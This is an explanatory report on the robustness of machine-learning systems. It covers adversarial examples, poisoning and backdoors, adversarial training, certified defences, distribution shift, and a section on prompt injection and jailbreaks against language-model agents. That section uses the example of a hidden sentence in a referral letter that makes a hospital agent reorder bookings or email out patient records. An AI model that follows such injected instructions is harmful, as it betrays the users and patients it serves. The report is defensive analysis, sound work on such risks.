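A useful feature that loses its correlation with the label under attack is *non-robust*. Ordinary training does not distinguish non-robust features from robust ones. A classifier learns whatever helps predict the label, which may include faint patterns across the whole image that a person would never notice.

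To test whether such patterns exist, they slightly altered each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class. Then they changed its label to match. A photograph that anyone would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these altered photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, it should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. When they had picked the new labels at random, it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original photographs.

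In a harder version, they gave each class one fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. A classifier that relied on visible features would then have called real dogs cats, but this one still scored 43.7%. This lower figure is better evidence for non-robust features because, with random labels, the alterations may have slightly strengthened some visible features of the new class, which could account for a small part of the 63.3%.

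Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only the features used by an attack-resistant classifier. A new classifier trained on it in the ordinary way was much more resistant than one trained on the original data. Only the data had changed, so near-linear components cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. Their theory also explains why attacks on one model often work on others, since models trained on similar data would learn the same faint patterns.

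The two explanations are compatible. A network could add up thousands of tiny effects, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe, and those effects could come from real patterns in the data. But non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. People can also partly recognize what the machine responds to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, cites experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image and, for most of the images, did so well above chance.

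If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a developer cannot expect the problem to disappear as classifiers become more accurate. Non-robust features improve accuracy on ordinary test data, so a more accurate classifier could even depend on them more.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning happens before the system goes into use. Developers who collect training data from the internet let strangers contribute to it, and developers who build on someone else's model inherit any tampering. The attacker does not always need to control the labels. In *clean-label* poisoning, they add altered images with correct labels, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack.

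Backdoors are especially hard to find by testing. If a classifier has learned to answer "no pneumonia" whenever a certain mark appears, it still performs normally on every X-ray without the mark. The developer's test data are unlikely to contain the mark, so the test score looks normal.

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues measures how much damage altered training data can do, although it was not a study of poisoning. With fixed wrong labels, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 95.3% to 43.7%. This is an extreme case, because they altered every image and a poisoner usually controls only some. Anyone who looked at the labels would also have noticed that they were wrong. The more worrying result for a developer is that the classifier learned from patterns no reviewer could have seen.

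### Attacks in front of the camera

An attacker who cannot edit a digital image may be able to alter the scene in front of the camera. Researchers have misled face recognition systems with printed spectacle frames, and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Such alterations have to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, so they are harder to design than changes to a file.

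Fraudsters have used cruder methods on a large scale. Several US state agencies used ID.me, a face recognition service, to verify the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a person), or held up pictures or videos of someone else. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded, but federal prosecutors say a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me in a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

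### Instructions hidden in data

Language models have a further weakness in how they receive input. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the web page the user wants summarised all arrive as one sequence of text, and the model calculates a continuation from the whole sequence. A well-written database program, by contrast, receives commands and data separately, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the program stores it as a name.

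Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritise their own instructions. But the model learns this priority from examples, much as a classifier learns to recognise dogs, so it is a strong tendency that an unusual input can override.

*Prompt injection* exploits this weakness by placing instructions in material that the model reads. For example, if a hospital uses an agent to read referral letters and book appointments, somebody could add a sentence to a letter telling the reader to put this patient ahead of all the others. The agent might follow that instruction, whereas a clerk would see that it was part of the letter and had no authority.

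A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a crime. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered when the word was drawn with typed characters. A human reader would understand both versions the same way, as with an adversarial image.

In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker and wants to get around the developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection the user is normally a victim and the attacker is whoever wrote the letter or web page. The injected instruction doesn't have to ask for anything forbidden, since booking appointments is the agent's job, so a filter for dangerous topics would let it through. Attackers can also combine the two by putting a jailbreak inside a web page. Vassilev and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for some attacks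 by users, and call the kind that arrives through a document *indirect* prompt injection.

The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent can only summarise letters, the worst result is a false summary. If it can also send email or run commands on the hospital's computers, it could send patients' records to a stranger.

### Do real attackers bother with tiny changes?

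Much of the research on image classifiers assumes that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences shared this assumption, and doubted that it described any real threat. They could not find a compelling example of a product or service that somebody would have to attack with undetectable changes.

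Many researchers had used the example of a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues replied that someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. That requires no knowledge of machine learning, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. People who stream a boxing match illegally don't need subtle changes either. They can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, and viewers will put up with it as long as they can follow the fight.

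Some attackers don't need to alter the input. If a classifier misses 8% of pneumonia cases, somebody who keeps submitting ordinary X-rays will soon find one that it gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. They point out that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier.

Later evidence from real attacks mostly supports them. Apruzzese and colleagues, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, studied a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group's observation that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used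 gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions. Neither finding rules out more sophisticated attacks, because a page that fooled the phishing detector completely would not have been among the uncertain samples, and an intruder who evades detection may leave no evidence.

The main reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that small-change attacks are useful even if no criminal uses them, because they reveal a system's worst-case behaviour. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search might find it. If a determined attacker with full knowledge of the system can't make it fail, chance events within the same limits probably won't either.

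A failed test does not show how likely the harmful input is. Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change threat model is "highly limited", but think that a system which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This is plausible when real attackers have more freedom than the test allows, as spammers do. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a system will withstand real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues defeated a digit classifier on every image by altering only the background, although it had resisted every published small-change attack of the kind it was built to resist.

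Ian Goodfellow, an author of both papers, argues separately in the earlier one that, for security, the share of inputs that cause errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find those errors, repeat them and use them against several models. Errors found with the gradient-sign method are predictable in this way, however rare they are among all possible images.

The objection is weaker for language models. An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page can write anything, as long as the model reads it, instead of making small changes to a given text. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study attackers with this kind of freedom.

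The advice to start with the attacker's real options can reveal ways to defeat an image-classification system without fooling the model. A policyholder who wants to cheat an insurer could upload a sick relative's X-ray instead of altering the pixels of their own. The classifier would correctly report pneumonia, and the insurer would pay a policyholder who doesn't have it.

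## How well do defences against attack hold?

An insurer can catch the sick relative's X-ray by checking whose chest it shows, but altered pixels call for a defence in the classifier itself. The most widely studied one is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the classifier during training and trains it to classify the altered images correctly.

### Training on attacked images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

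$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the change δ from the permitted set *S* that makes the loss *L* as large as possible. In the outer part, the developer picks the model's internal numbers θ to make this worst-case loss small on average. The formula is almost the same as the one for adversarial error, but *L* varies smoothly, so a training procedure can reduce it in small steps.

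In practice, training alternates between two steps for each small batch of images. Projected gradient descent first searches for a damaging version of each image, using the current network. The developer then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on those altered images, keeping the correct labels. A theorem from optimisation implies that this adjustment moves θ in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, provided the search has found the true worst case. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the search is only approximate, but the loss fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

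Adversarial training requires a strong attack and a large network. At larger perturbation sizes, networks trained only against the one-step gradient-sign attack learned to handle its predictable output but had no resistance to the multi-step version. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave the same answer for every image.

A large network given adversarial training classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack that could change each colour value in a pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Without adversarial training, the same design scored 95.2% on unaltered photographs. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, RobustBench's public leaderboard, lists a similar network without adversarial training at 94.78% before an attack and 0.00% during one. Adversarial training therefore gave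 real protection, but it raised the error rate on unaltered photographs from 4.8% to 12.7%.

Attackers who knew less about the network did worse. When they used images designed to fool a separately trained copy, the original network still classified 64.2% of them correctly.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training spends most of its computing time searching for images that fool the model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust models also need more data, and their best CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million synthetic images.

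The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is harder to see, because papers on defences rarely report the accuracy of an undefended model. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up that figure for 186 robust models. Where he found one for exactly the same network design, the robust models were less accurate by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14 points on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 8.5 points on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). These are averages under limits on the change to each pixel value, and the undefended figures come from different papers with different training recipes, so the gaps are approximate.

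Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues, whose theoretical analysis found an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness, and Pang and colleagues, who later argued that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues would explain a conflict, since a network that ignores them gives up some useful information. The loss has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% accuracy on unaltered photographs, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 percentage points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

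Defences offer weak protection against changes outside the permitted set *S*. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier held up well against changes of the size it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they were slightly larger. A change can also fall outside *S* because it is of a different kind. For example, a limit on how much each pixel may change (ℓ∞) rules out large changes to a few pixels, whereas a limit on the overall size of the change (ℓ2) allows them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a study of automated robustness testing, took ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and found an average gap of 23.5 points when it counted the worst result across several such limits. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise concludes that adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another.

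This is a serious problem for the insurer because its customers have no reason to stay within these limits. A developer can add more kinds of change to the training, but each one takes more computing time, and the training still leaves out changes nobody has thought of.

### What a certificate proves

A tester who fails to break an adversarially trained classifier may not have searched hard enough. A *certificate* removes that doubt for a particular input by proving that no change within a stated region will alter the classifier's answer.

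*Randomised smoothing* produces certificates for almost any classifier. The program makes many copies of an X-ray, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this majority vote is certain to survive. With two possible answers, the radius is

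$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the probability that the underlying classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the classifier answers "pneumonia" on 99% of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. No change with an overall size ‖δ‖₂ below 1.16 can turn the majority against "pneumonia".

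The proof works because altering the X-ray only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps with the old one. Cohen and colleagues asked which underlying classifier would lose the most "pneumonia" answers in such a shift, given the value of *p*. It turns out to be a linear one, and its share of "pneumonia" answers falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

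In the example, a change of size 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to about 91% at worst. A change of size 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where the vote can flip. Every other classifier with the same *p* does at least as well, so the guarantee holds regardless of how the network works inside.

A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to a picture. Within it, an attacker could turn one pixel value from black to white, or change all 150,528 values of an ordinary ImageNet picture by only about three quarters of one brightness level each. The usual ImageNet test lets an attacker change every value by 4 levels, which makes an overall change of size 6.1, far beyond what the certificate covers.

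In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius increases. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
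| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. Certification is also slow, because nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, which took 110 seconds per image and left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Classifying an image without certifying the result took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

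*Formal verification* analyses the network's arithmetic instead of relying on random sampling. Exact methods use logic solvers or integer programming to determine whether any permitted change would alter the answer. Conservative methods calculate a range that must contain each unit's output. For example, if a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, and the permitted changes keep *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes these ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for "pneumonia" ends up above the highest possible score for "no pneumonia", no permitted change can alter the answer. The ranges tend to widen as they pass through the layers, so the verifier may fail to certify an image even when no attack could change the answer.

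Network size has been the main obstacle to proving that a defence holds. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and neither exact nor conservative methods had worked on networks big enough for ImageNet. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still finds no defence that combines provable guarantees, large scale and practical protection.

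Even a valid certificate covers less than buyers may assume. It guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same when an image is altered within a set radius, but not that the answer is correct. A classifier can therefore miss a case of pneumonia and still have a valid certificate for that X-ray. Each certificate applies to one image, so the next patient's X-ray needs its own. Certificates also do not cover rotated images, stickers or other changes beyond the radius, or tampering with the training data.

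*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes a "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues as breaking certified defences. Because a correct proof cannot be refuted, such an attack has to use changes that the proof does not cover, but these would work just as well for someone trying to cheat an insurer. An attacker can also make the program decline to answer without formally changing the smoothed classifier's answer, by choosing a change just inside the certified radius that splits the vote almost evenly.

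### Defences that failed

Most published defences have had no proof that they work, and many were later broken. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers could evade ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. If a defence rounds every pixel value, for instance, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the values were not rounded.

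An *adaptive attack* is one designed around a particular defence. Researchers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate such attacks.

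*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that assembles attacks to suit each defence. It beat AutoAttack, the standard automated test, on 10 of 24 defences, finding between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples, and was about as strong or slightly stronger on the rest. A standard test can therefore overestimate a defence's robustness by a wide margin, and a tester cannot know in advance which defences will be affected.

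### The current standings for image classifiers

RobustBench compares defences under identical conditions. It tests each classifier with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which use the classifier's gradient and some of which only submit images. The *robust accuracy* is the share of images that the classifier still gets right. Some defences proved weak early on. One, published at a major computer-vision conference in 2019, scored 89.16% on unaltered photographs and 0.28% under attack.

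Bunzel's figures from July 2026 give the leading models. The last column shows the best ordinary model, which has no protection.

| Collection | Permitted change per value | Leader, unaltered images | Leader, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

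An attacker with full knowledge of the best CIFAR-10 model can still fool it on about one photograph in four, and the best ImageNet model gives wrong answers for 38% of attacked photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from about 44% for Mądry and colleagues' model to 65.87% in late 2020, then by less than ten percentage points over the next four years. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have lost interest in competing.

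All three leaders use the finishing step introduced in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). At many points inside an adversarially trained model, it replaces values close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations, which an attacker could exploit, and keeps larger ones. The step raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs.

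The step deserves some suspicion because of the history of obfuscated gradients. Amini and colleagues note that the gradient through their operation is zero near the average, which is why they add it after training. A zero gradient can also hinder an attacker's search without making the model more robust. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't need gradients, so it would probably expose an entirely false gain, but an adaptive attack might still undo some of the gain. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, invites adaptive attacks from outsiders, particularly where AutoAttack signals that a score may be too high. Most of the leaders' robustness comes from the underlying models, which scored 73.71% and 59.56% without this step.

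Results on ImageNet vary considerably among the models below the leader. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for other RobustBench models on the same 1,000 photographs. One model classified 75.3% of the unaltered photographs and 38.8% of the attacked ones correctly, while another scored 75.0% and 53.6%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy on unaltered photographs would consider the two models equally good.

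A perfect score may not be possible. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to many training runs to predict how robustness grows with model size and the amount and quality of training data. They predicted that robustness on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They then showed people images that had fooled their best model and estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Their human study was small, but it suggests that the leading model's 75% is closer to the practical maximum than it appears. Reaching that maximum with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

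Whether a robust model is worth having also depends on how often attacks occur. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 5.9 percentage points more of the unaltered photographs right than the robust leader. Suppose it gets none of the attacked ones right, as the ordinary network on RobustBench did, and attackers alter a share *q* of all photographs. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if

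$$75.28\,q > 5.9\,(1-q), \quad \text{which means} \quad q > 7.3\%$$

For Mądry and colleagues' model and the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, the threshold is about 15% if every mistake is equally serious. An insurer that loses thousands to each successful fraud might accept a robust model at a much lower rate of attack. In a hospital where hardly anybody has a reason to tamper with images, patients would probably be better off with the ordinary network, which is more accurate, as long as something else keeps tampered images out.

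### Why language models have no comparable score

RobustBench can compare defences because they are all tested on the same images, with the same limit on how much an attacker can change each image. The min-max formula also depends on such a limit, because the developer has to search the set *S* of allowed changes for the worst case. Prompt injection has no such limit, so there is no small set of changes for the developer to search or for a certificate to cover.

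The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, notes that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks and methods for adversarial testing. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a post on the OECD's AI blog that gives its authors' own views, describes the evidence on prompt injection as uneven and gives no success rates. It recommends evaluations in which attackers reuse, adapt and improve their methods. Researchers on image classifiers learned the same lesson from adaptive attacks.

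A published success rate for prompt injection means little unless readers also know who attacked, how many attempts they had and what counted as success. Suppose a hospital tests its letter-reading agent on 50 referral letters, trying 20 hidden instructions in each, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. That is 2% of attempts, but if each success involved a different letter, the attack worked on 40% of letters. A skilled person who rewrites the instruction after each failure would probably do better than a program that works through a fixed list. "Success" might mean anything from repeating the hidden sentence in a summary to emailing patient records to a stranger.

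Jailbreaks raise the same problem of comparison. The OECD blog post cites research suggesting that some attacks work across different harmful tasks and sometimes different models.

Poisoning needs separate defences because a model can contain a backdoor before it receives any malicious input. The blog post cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents could create a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Developers had often assumed that an attacker would need a sizeable share of the training data, which would have made large models safer. Microsoft researchers have developed ways to detect backdoors in finished models, but according to the blog post, such techniques are not yet reliable for all models and settings.

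### Harden the model or limit the damage?

Developers can try to make the model itself resist injected instructions. Some train it to give the developer's instructions priority over text from users and third parties. Others add separate classifiers that look for attacks in the model's input, output or internal activity. Others transform outside text so that the model can recognise it as such.

Hardening lets the agent keep all its abilities. The hospital's agent can still read letters from anyone and email anyone, and its users don't have to configure or approve anything. Hardening can also help with attacks that misuse an action the agent is supposed to perform. If a hidden sentence asks for an earlier appointment, only something that understands the letter can tell that the sentence has no authority. But all these measures are probabilistic, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. They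 lower the attacker's chances by an amount that depends on the attacker.

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what they can achieve. Security engineers have long done this by running a program in an isolated environment, blocking its access to files and networks, and giving it only the permissions its task requires. These restrictions are outside the model, so an attacker cannot bypass them by persuading the model. The forum recommends them for this reason and warns against relying on detection alone, even though its members build the models and would gain commercially from claiming that hardening was enough.

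Practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. As a rule of thumb, an agent with all three can leak secrets if somebody sends it the right text. The hospital's agent has all three because it sees patient records, reads letters from strangers and can send email. Limiting its email to approved addresses would block that route for stolen records, whatever instructions a letter contained.

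It would not stop the agent from moving one patient to the front of the queue, because that requires no email. The hospital could take away the agent's power to set priorities, or require a clerk to approve every urgent booking. Either would work, but the agent would then save the hospital less time. The forum makes a similar point about recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from incoming email every day, where permissions that expire after each use would remove much of the benefit of automating them.

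Human approval lets somebody catch an irreversible action before it happens, whether it results from an attack or an error. But a clerk who sees a hundred requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, may start to click "approve" without reading. The forum warns that such arrangements can create an illusion of oversight, and that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. Approval is therefore most useful for a few consequential actions, and the restrictions are needed for the rest.

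Restrictions and hardening complement each other. Restrictions should come first where a single successful attack would be disastrous, because the worst loss then doesn't depend on an uncertain success rate. Hardening matters more for what the restrictions must still allow.

### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

Separating untrusted content from commands comes closest to a reliable defence. The forum describes a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a short program before acting on it. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about how it may be used. For the hospital, the program might read a letter, extract the patient's name and the type of appointment, and make the booking. A sentence in the letter can't add a step that sends the records elsewhere, because the steps come from the user's request and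 the letter supplies only data. The forum describes this guarantee as deterministic and a detector's protection as probabilistic.

The guarantee covers the commands, not the truth of the data. If the letter falsely describes the patient as an emergency, the agent may extract "emergency" and book an urgent appointment, as a clerk might. The rules also have to be right, because an interpreter will enforce even a rule that lets records go to the wrong address.

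The design is also better suited to tasks whose steps the user settles in advance, such as booking whatever appointment a letter requests. An agent asked to "deal with my inbox" has to decide what to do from the emails it reads. Some of them will contain legitimate requests, so the agent must judge which requests to follow, and that judgement is again probabilistic. Developers can rule out hijacked commands when an agent's steps are fixed beforehand, but neither the forum's brief nor the OECD blog post shows that anyone can do so when an agent chooses its next step based on a stranger's text.

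## Why does performance change on new data?

The X-ray classifier in the earlier example missed 8% of pneumonia cases at its first hospital and 21% at another, although nobody had tampered with the images.

### What a test score guarantees

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on *n* randomly chosen X-rays. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the measured error rate ε̂ differs from the true rate ε by more than a margin *t*:

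$$\Pr\big(|\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

With 10,000 test X-rays, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than 2 percentage points is below 0.1%. This holds for any classifier and any disease, provided that the test cases are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the cases the developer wants to know about. Statisticians call these conditions the independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) assumption.

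The assumption fails at a second hospital, and *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the guarantee then fails too. A larger test set from the first hospital doesn't help. With a million X-rays, the developer would almost certainly know the error rate there to within 0.2 points, but would know no more about the second hospital than before.

Ben Braiek and Khomh use the term *train-serving skew* for when models do well in development but badly in use, and trace it partly to how developers select their data. For example, if a developer keeps only X-rays on which two radiologists agreed, the doubtful cases are missing from both the training and test data. The classifier first processes such cases when it is used on real patients.

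### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Let *x* be an input, such as an X-ray, and *y* the outcome, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Let *p* denote probabilities in the development data and *q* those in the new setting. Researchers name a shift from *p* to *q* after the part of the distribution that changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
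| Covariate shift | Inputs: $q(x)\neq p(x)$ | $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$ | A program that judges the mood of posts moves to another social network, where people discuss other subjects but express moods in the same words |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | Frequency of outcomes: $q(y)\neq p(y)$ | $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$ | More people have flu in January, but flu causes the same symptoms as in June |
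| Concept shift | Relation between inputs and outcomes: $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$ | $q(x)=p(x)$ | Two people receive the same newsletter, and only one of them considers it spam |

The social-network example comes from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). Whether it is more reasonable to assume covariate shift or label shift depends partly on what causes what. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes covariate shift as typical of tasks that predict an effect from its causes. Diagnosis predicts a disease from the symptoms it causes, so *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, recommends assuming label shift.

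A move to a new hospital can involve all three, and unlabelled images from the new hospital won't show which ones occurred. They can show that the inputs look different, but Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that no statistical test can confirm that covariate shift is the right description, because that would require knowing that the relation between images and diagnoses had stayed the same.

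### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

Label shift can make a test much less useful even when the test itself stays the same. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in two clinics, using a test that detects 90% of ill patients (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (90% specificity).

| | 10% of patients ill | 1% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 90 | 9 |
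| Ill, negative result | 10 | 1 |
| Healthy, positive result | 90 | 99 |
| Healthy, negative result | 810 | 891 |
| Positive results that are correct | 50% | 8.3% |

The last row is the *positive predictive value*. For prevalence π, the share of patients who are ill, it is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

In the second clinic, eleven of every twelve patients with a positive result are healthy. Sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy are 90% in both clinics, so a developer who reported only those figures would not reveal the difference.

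A clinic that knows its own prevalence can calculate the new value from the formula if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. For example, a clinic that screens people without symptoms will have fewer ill patients and probably milder cases, which are harder to detect.

Prevalence can also be higher in the new data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and tested on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. The researchers set separate thresholds for the NIH and Mount Sinai tests so that the network caught 95% of the cases in each. The network separated sick from healthy patients less well at Mount Sinai, but 40.1%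 of its positive results there were correct, compared with 1.5% at NIH.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

The gap in prevalence had a worse effect when Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both hospitals. They had 158,323 X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. They reported results as AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen pneumonia image higher than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

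| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both together | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's images were tested separately. The combined test also compares images from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH, so a network can rank most pairs correctly by recognising which hospital each image came from. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

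A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only when they looked at the images.

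This is *shortcut learning*: a model relies on something that correlates with the outcome in its training data but isn't reliably connected to it. To test whether the difference in prevalence encouraged the shortcut, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

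| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

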